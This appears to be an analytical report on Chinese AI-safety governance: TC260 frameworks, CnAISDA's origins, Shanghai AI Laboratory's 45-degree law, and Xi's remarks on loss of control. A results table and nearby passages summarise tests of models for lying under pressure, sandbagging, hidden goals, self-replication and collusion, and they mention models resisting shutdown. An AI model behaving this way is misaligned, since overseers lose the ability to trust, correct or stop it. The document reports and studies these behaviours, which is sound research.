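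At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. The priorities TC260 published four days later were more ordinary: risk classification, companies' safety capabilities, humanlike AI companions, agents, guardrails, and the protection of data and personal information. Loss of control is not listed by name, though standards for agents and guardrails could cover parts of it. The working group's mandate includes a new standards plan, and including a standard on shutdown or self-replication would be a much stronger commitment than adding another paragraph to the framework.

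### The ethics-safety guidelines of May 2026

TC260 returned to ethics on 19 May 2026, when the committee published TC260-005, a set of "ethics-safety" guidelines for AI applications. SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) translates TC260's explanation of them. The explanation lists six ways AI applications affect ethical safety. The first is a challenge to "human dominance", and the others concern public order, overreliance on AI, discrimination, health and fundamental rights, and the environment.

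TC260 sets out nine principles. The seventh is to ensure control and trustworthiness, which TC260 explains as meaning that "control remains with humans". Maintaining human control is also one of three minimum requirements, along with preventing the misuse of data and paying attention to vulnerable groups.

Much of this closely resembles the 2021 norms, and so do the requests that service providers offer an opt-out and prepare for emergency intervention. The national expert committee does not seem to have revised its norms, so a standards committee under the CAC has in effect taken over part of the work of revising them.

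The guidelines may have little to do with frontier risk. "Human dominance" could refer to a contest with a superintelligent system, or merely to managers letting software make their decisions. The explanation focuses on health, social governance, news, knowledge production and finance. The guidelines are written for people who develop, provide or use AI applications, so they would offer little practical help to a company worried that its unreleased model might copy itself. Like the framework, they are a non-binding reference document.

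Still, TC260 put human control first among its ethical concerns in 2026, although by then it could have addressed the subject under its separate category for derivative risks or in its working group on safety.

### Inheritance or a convenient slot

The ethics label of 2024 may have come from earlier Chinese writing on AI ethics, which had dealt with loss of control for years. Zeng and Sun had classed even the destruction of humanity as an ethical issue. The framework's first version also contains "agile governance", a favourite phrase of the national expert committee. A drafter who had read these documents would have found it natural to put AI that seizes control under ethics.

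The Global AI Governance Initiative deals with human control alongside risk testing, not under ethics, so it does not explain why the Framework's drafters chose the ethics heading. They must have had another reason, such as habit, a colleague's influence or a lack of alternatives.

The drafters placed loss of control under ethics largely because they had no better category for it. Discrimination, changing views on having children and an AI takeover have little in common except that none of them is a cybersecurity problem. Weapons misuse was also largely a prediction in 2024, but the drafters could treat it as a matter of "dual-use items", an established subject of export controls. Loss of control did not fit an established subject in this way. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) still found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature,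 which suggests that ethics scholars had not developed the concept in any depth.

The wording of the 2024 item also suggests a source other than ethics documents. Self-replication and power seeking do not appear in the 2019 principles or the 2021 norms, but they do appear in the Beijing red lines of March 2024 and in the wider international literature on loss of control. Self-awareness, a more philosophical worry, is the exception. Zeng had raised it in China, as had the 2021 paper on self-improving AI. The heading could come from ethics work even if most of the sentence under it came from safety research.

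Later versions provide evidence for both explanations. Once the drafters had reports of models resisting shutdown, they listed this behaviour among model risks, as one would expect if they had used "ethical" to label things that had not happened yet. But in both 2025 and 2026 they kept the general idea of AI escaping human control beside ethics, although they could have separated the two.

Another, more orderly explanation is that the drafters may have used the ethics heading for the effects of technical faults on people in general. In version 1.0, bias appears twice, first as a flaw in algorithms and then under ethical risks as discrimination in society. On this reading, loss of control had no matching technical entry in 2024 because little such behaviour had been observed, and one was added in version 3.0.

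Convenience seems the more likely reason that the framework lists loss of control among ethical risks. It explains why loss of control comes at the end of a list of varied risks and has no specific remedy. If the placement came from earlier ethics work, the framework should also have adopted some of that work's remedies, such as continuing research on more advanced AI or a user's right to stop a system, but neither is among its measures for ethical risks. Still, ethics was a convenient category partly because earlier Chinese writers had already used the word for risks of this kind.

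Evidence about who drafted version 1.0 could settle the question. The most useful evidence would be the name and background of whoever wrote the three ethical risks. Inheritance would be much more plausible if that person had served on the national expert committee, worked with Zeng or helped to write CAICT's ethics documents. An early draft would also help. If it listed loss of control under model risks or in a separate category, the later move to ethics would look like a compromise. If it already listed loss of control under ethics and cited the 2021 norms, that would suggest inheritance.

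Participants' recollections of any argument over where to put the item would be better evidence of whether the category was inherited than a list of contributing institutions or knowing whether ethicists took part. A large university or laboratory employs both ethicists and cybersecurity engineers, so a list of institutions would not show which of them contributed. Even if no ethicists took part, an engineer at CNCERT could have borrowed the category from a published document.

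## Two frontier-safety bodies with no 2019 ethics document of their own

BAAI, the national expert committee and the AIIA all wrote about AI ethics in 2019, and all three, or their members, later had some part in work on frontier risk. Their history can't show whether the later work depended on the ethics work. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and Shanghai AI Laboratory offer a partial check, because neither existed in 2019. CnAISDA represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. The laboratory builds large models and tests them for dangerous abilities. If both took up frontier risk for reasons unrelated to AI ethics, the ethics institutions were at most one of several routes to frontier-risk work.

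### From the extinction statement to rival bids

In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and industry figures joined more than a hundred scientists and thinkers from other countries in signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That October, some of China's most prominent AI scientists met Western colleagues in Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In a signed letter, they called coordinated global action "critical" to keep uncontrolled frontier AI development from endangering humanity.

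The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park followed in November. Britain made frontier risk the main subject, and its decision to invite China was controversial. Wu Zhaohui, then China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session about keeping AI under human control. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the summit.

Bletchley probably mattered more than the earlier statement and letter, which committed only their signatories, because the Chinese government itself accepted a declaration there that mentions catastrophic harm. The summit also gave rise to AI safety institutes, which other countries soon had and China did not.

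Singer and colleagues, who wrote the fullest account of CnAISDA, saw no sign of a Chinese institute until the panel at BAAI's conference in June 2024. Several groups then began to compete for the role of China's institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent it. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

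The phrase on Zeng's slide is an exact translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA adopted five months later. Zeng may have proposed the network, or may have known about other people's plans for it. Either way, Zeng, who had drafted two sets of ethics principles in 2019, was close to the project before its launch.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA first appeared publicly in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua University hosted the event with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute. MIRI's founding date of June 2025 seems to be a mistake, since that is when Singer and colleagues published their paper on the association.

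CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last two are both under the industry ministry, and the Center had done little international work on AI. Each member keeps its own identity, and the government avoids choosing one over the others. Canada, France and India had also spread the job across several organisations.

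CnAISDA's main purpose is to engage with foreigners. In mid-2025 its website appeared to exist only in English, and its name puts "safety" first in English but "development" first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at the association at that time, and no sign that it would test Chinese models itself. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and tests models from leading companies.

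The organisers presented a document with six proposals. They wanted the United Nations to be the central forum, with safety institutes sharing good practice alongside it. They also wanted countries to be able to curb the spread and operation of "dangerous models", and to cooperate against terrorists and criminals who use AI. The third proposal is the most relevant to frontier risk. Its English version calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" that would apply to any system whose dangers could be catastrophic or existential.

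The Chinese version is weaker. It includes the red lines and the catastrophic and existential risks, but it only calls for early warning (预警) about such systems where the English has thresholds. Developers can test whether a system crosses a threshold, whereas officials can issue a warning without having set any limit in advance. The difference may be a translator's choice, but it fits an organisation that was more ambitious abroad than at home.

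In a newspaper article, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, presented CnAISDA as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. She also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that publishing powerful systems could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but thought outsiders could find their faults more easily. Her defense of open models is hard to reconcile with curbing the spread of dangerous ones, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

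### Carnegie's explanation

Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, attribute CnAISDA to "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea for years and use whatever openings they get. In their account, a small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s. The international statements and Bletchley made the subject respectable, and the foreign institutes gave the group a model to copy. Its members had both government connections and foreign contacts, so they could design a body that would fit Chinese politics. The leadership, they argue, supported CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in the global discussion.

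This account rests on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. It explains well the timing, the English website and the absence of model testing, since a government mainly interested in foreign participation would not have needed testing. It explains less well why this coalition succeeded, because the rival bidders had the same international opening and some were also well connected. A network may have been the easiest way to end the contest.

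Foreign influence also can't fully explain the launch document. By early 2025 interest in catastrophic risk had faded among the newer institutes, and neither France nor India mentioned the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced their institutes that January. CnAISDA's founders could have followed them with a bland programme on inclusion and trust. They included existential risk instead, which suggests that some of them were worried about it.

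### CnAISDA after Paris

CnAISDA's first major public activity after the launch was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), this was the first time one of the conference's main sessions had focused on AI safety. At the session, CAICT's president warned about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CnAISDA also released the industry alliance's revised safety commitments.

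Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), told the session that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the NDRC might be the department behind the association. If so, the sponsor of China's safety institute was the economic planning agency, not the science ministry, which had sponsored the ethics committee.

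A year later CnAISDA was still mainly a coalition. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) places it in a wider network with Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue's institute, Zeng's Beijing-AISI, CAICT and TC260. Paul Triolo, who wrote the part on safety, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because Beijing often divides such work among overlapping bodies. This reasonably describes how China governs technology. But all the concrete work he describes comes from the separate institutions, and CnAISDA appears to have added little beyond a shared name and a platform.

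### The laboratory's first safety tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory's relevant publications begin only in November 2023, when it first posted FLAMES, its test of models' values. Safety was not the laboratory's stated purpose. PsySafe, which followed in January 2024, examines whether groups of AI agents become dangerous when testers give them "dark triad" personality traits, such as manipulativeness and callousness.

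SALAD-Bench, from February 2024, is the first of these that clearly concerns frontier risk. It has more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattack, malware and psychological manipulation. FLAMES is closer to ethics. Some of its questions test for Chinese values such as harmony, which was also the first of the national expert committee's 2019 principles, but harmony is so common in Chinese public language that the overlap is weak evidence of any connection.

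By these dates, the laboratory's frontier work began at least a year after ChatGPT and close to the Bletchley summit. Work on SALAD-Bench may well have started before the summit, since a large set of test questions takes months to write and check. ChatGPT is the more likely trigger, because it made the risks easier to imagine and led Chinese laboratories to build the kind of model that these tests are for.

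### The 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented a more general idea at the World AI Conference in July 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), with Zhou as senior author, developed it that December. The paper describes a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Ideally, both improve at the same rate, which gives a line at 45 degrees. Real development falls well below that line because capability has grown faster than safety.

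The "law" is a recommendation. It is hard to apply literally because the angle of the line depends on the units, and capability and safety have no common unit. A developer could make the line steeper by choosing a more generous safety score. The idea has still been politically useful. At the CnAISDA session in 2025, the NDRC's Huo praised it as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

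The paper's more practical part concerns two kinds of limit. Red lines mark the area where capability is so far ahead of safety that a catastrophe, possibly an existential one, could follow. Yang and colleagues cite the five that IDAIS published in Beijing in March 2024. Yellow lines are early-warning thresholds below which a model needs only basic testing and above which it needs stricter checks. Yang and colleagues meant the yellow lines to extend existing policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

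This is the best evidence that the international dialogues influenced Chinese work, because a state-backed laboratory built their conclusions into its scheme within nine months. Chinese scientists helped write the red lines and BAAI co-hosted the meeting, so the source was not purely foreign.

### Seven risks and eighteen models

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for developers to manage severe risks from general-purpose models. The lab's companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applies the framework to 18 models.

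The researchers describe each threat by where the model is deployed, who or what causes the harm, and which ability makes the harm possible. For a biological weapon, these might be a public chatbot, a malicious novice, and skill at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They also identify an unacceptable outcome, called the red line, and realistic situations that could lead to it, called yellow lines.

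The lines create three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone normally and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. The industry alliance left suspension out of its 2024 commitments.

Eight of the models came from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

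| Risk | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden text; going from a software weakness to a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; dangerous knowledge, and refusal to share it | Most models might be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
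| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to follow the developer's | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Setting up a complete working copy on other machines without supervision | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
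| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No model reached the red zone for any risk. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores than older ones on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. The researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and they wanted more detailed study of how an attack would work.

The self-replication result is less reassuring than it looks because the laboratory's other self-replication experiment that year had a much worse result. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. The laboratory also left its own InternLM models off the list of 18, so readers can't compare them with the others.

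The results quickly became dated. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that the risk indices on Concordia's own frontier-risk monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform's thresholds may differ from the laboratory's, but a clean result for models from mid-2025 is weak evidence about their successors.

### Foreign safety policies as sources

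The laboratory took most of its ideas from abroad. The researchers cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the American evaluator METR on frontier risk in the report's introduction, but no Chinese ethics document. They ran their tests of agents' general abilities on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Some of their terms, such as "sandbagging" for deliberate failure in tests, come from the English-language literature on loss of control. The idea of suspending work at a red line resembles parts of the Seoul commitments and of the company policies behind them.

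There are two domestic traces, both in the wording. The researchers call AI safety a "global public good", also the theme of the 2024 paper that Xue Lan led. The word "trustworthy" recurs throughout the 2024 paper on the 45-degree law, and it was the slogan of the white paper that CAICT wrote with a JD laboratory in 2021, around the time Zhou left JD. But "trustworthy AI" is also a common phrase in Europe and America, and neither trace affects the choice of risks, tests or limits.

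### An evaluator without legal powers

Triolo regards the laboratory as perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier models, partly because it trains such models itself. It also runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform. But as a model developer it might be asked to judge its competitors, and it depends on government support and has commercial interests. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve it.

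Triolo also sees a division of labour in which researchers in Shanghai build the tools for testing models, while Xue's institute and Zeng's group in Beijing work on which risks matter and how governments should respond. People with an ethics background would naturally take up the second kind of work, so the ethics period may have influenced who does what in Chinese AI safety, though it was not necessary for the technical work.

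Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference and wrote another part of the same report, is much more sceptical. Graylin's contacts said that Chinese developers treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the developers' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Both this account and Triolo's can be true, because Shanghai AI Laboratory can produce good tests for self-replication while the companies that build the most widely used models ignore them.

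### When China's leaders spoke about it

Chinese officials soon began to talk about controlling AI. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release and before the Bletchley summit, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI quotes the speech in a collection of encouraging Chinese statements. Zeng's warning about extinction seems to date from the same meeting, since a Chinese newspaper published his text the next day. In January 2024, Premier Li Qiang, answering a question at Davos, spoke of red lines that AI must not cross.

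The Party's main domestic documents came later and were vaguer. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party leadership, called for an oversight system for AI *anquan* without specifying the risks, though a regional official's commentary on the call mentioned the controllability of general-purpose large models.

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the 24 most senior Party officials. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) stresses self-reliance and practical applications. The official summary also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, as Singer and colleagues noted. It did not mention loss of control. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, was the outside expert at the session. Nobody has published what he told the Politburo,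 but three months later he said publicly that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what people can predict and control.

In 2026 Xi became more direct about AI risk. In January he raised loss of control at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). Nine days later he gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference. Near the end of the published speech, Xi's *Full text* (2026), he says governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

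Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identified this as Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. Arcesati doubted that Xi meant by it what Western safety researchers usually mean. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal had interpreted human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power as machines do more. Arcesati also noted that Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might mean he was worried about faults in the models themselves.

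The official summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) omits the sentence on loss of control. It keeps a line on ensuring that AI is "always under human control", which is the wording of the 2021 ethical norms. Officials had to shorten the speech and may have preferred the established phrase to the new one.

Xi put that older phrase at the end of a list that covered laws, technological monitoring, early warning, emergency response, and the prevention of malicious use. TC260 used the same sequence two months later in version 3.0 of its framework, so its drafters may have taken the clause on human control from this speech rather than directly from the 2023 initiative. Xi mentioned ethical principles separately, as the last of several tools for keeping AI safe, and did not treat loss of control as an ethical problem.

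### Paper counts and the order of events

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted about six Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month from April to October 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. That makes roughly 130 papers in 13 months. Alignment was the most common subject.

| Date | Abroad | In China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT released | |
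| April to October 2023 | Extinction statement; first IDAIS meeting | About 6 papers a month; the "stop button" speech |
| November 2023 to spring 2024 | Bletchley summit | Nearly 15 papers a month; SALAD-Bench |
| May to July 2024 | Seoul summit | Rival bids begin; 45-degree law; Third Plenum |
| February to April 2025 | Paris summit | CnAISDA launched; Politburo session on AI |
| July 2025 | | The laboratory's risk framework; CnAISDA's session in Shanghai |
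| July 2026 | | Xi's warning about loss of control |

The Bletchley summit probably did not cause most of the increase in papers, even though their number more than doubled at almost exactly that time. Many papers that appeared that winter must have been under way before November. Concordia AI chose the dividing date because its previous report had come out in October, so a monthly series might show a smoother rise.

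ChatGPT is a better candidate, though the count can't prove it, because the data begin five months after its release and there is no earlier level to compare with. Concordia AI also counted only papers on large models or on AI for science, so existing work on robustness or watermarking would begin to qualify as Chinese researchers moved from small models to large ones, even if they were no more worried than before. Still, by spring 2024 some tests covered power-seeking and help with weapons, whereas earlier ones had mostly covered bias and toxic language. By the end of the year, Concordia AI's database held more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, according to its *AI Safety in China*, and at least three state-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks.

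The summits are a better explanation for the institutions than for the papers. CnAISDA copied a type of body that did not exist before the Bletchley summit, and its founders launched it at a later summit in the same series. The general order of events also matches Sheehan's account for the Carnegie Endowment, in which concern grew among leading scientists before it reached senior policymakers.

Xi's warning came 44 months after ChatGPT and 32 months after the Bletchley summit, so neither ChatGPT nor the summits explain it very well. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers two reasons that explain it better, neither of which involves an ethics committee. While Chinese models were behind, officials could treat the safety of the most advanced systems as a distant problem, but by 2026 Chinese models were close to the frontier. China also wanted other countries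 to accept it as a leader on AI.

### Former committee members in both bodies

CnAISDA has no ethics document mainly because it is new, so it is a poor test of whether frontier risk could become a research topic without the ethics institutions. Singer and colleagues single out four people who built the association, and all but Andrew Yao are known to have had a part in the ethics documents of 2019. Its members include BAAI and CAICT, which produced or oversaw two of those documents.

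These people took the idea of an institute from Britain and the United States, and organizing it as a network had recent precedents in Canada, France and India. Their document on red lines and existential risk has little in common with the 2019 principles beyond the aim of making AI safe, controllable and reliable. They had a background in ethics but borrowed almost everything else. CnAISDA's example doesn't show whether people without that background could have won the government's trust.

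Shanghai AI Laboratory is a better test. Zhou had sat on the expert committee, but he took over the laboratory only in 2024, after it had posted FLAMES. He is also unlikely to have started SALAD-Bench, which came out early that year, so the laboratory was already working on safety without him. His influence is clearer in the 45-degree law and the risk framework, which might have looked different under another director. Even there, the limits come from IDAIS and foreign companies, and Zhou's technical career seems at least as relevant as his place on the committee.

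University research groups are a cleaner comparison than either body. Concordia AI identified 11 groups, mostly at universities, that had led much of China's frontier safety research by spring 2024. By then, a language-processing laboratory at Tianjin University had published OpenEval, which tested for power-seeking, self-awareness and cooperation with other AI systems. The laboratory has no obvious connection with the expert committee or the Beijing AI Principles, and it published these tests before CnAISDA existed.
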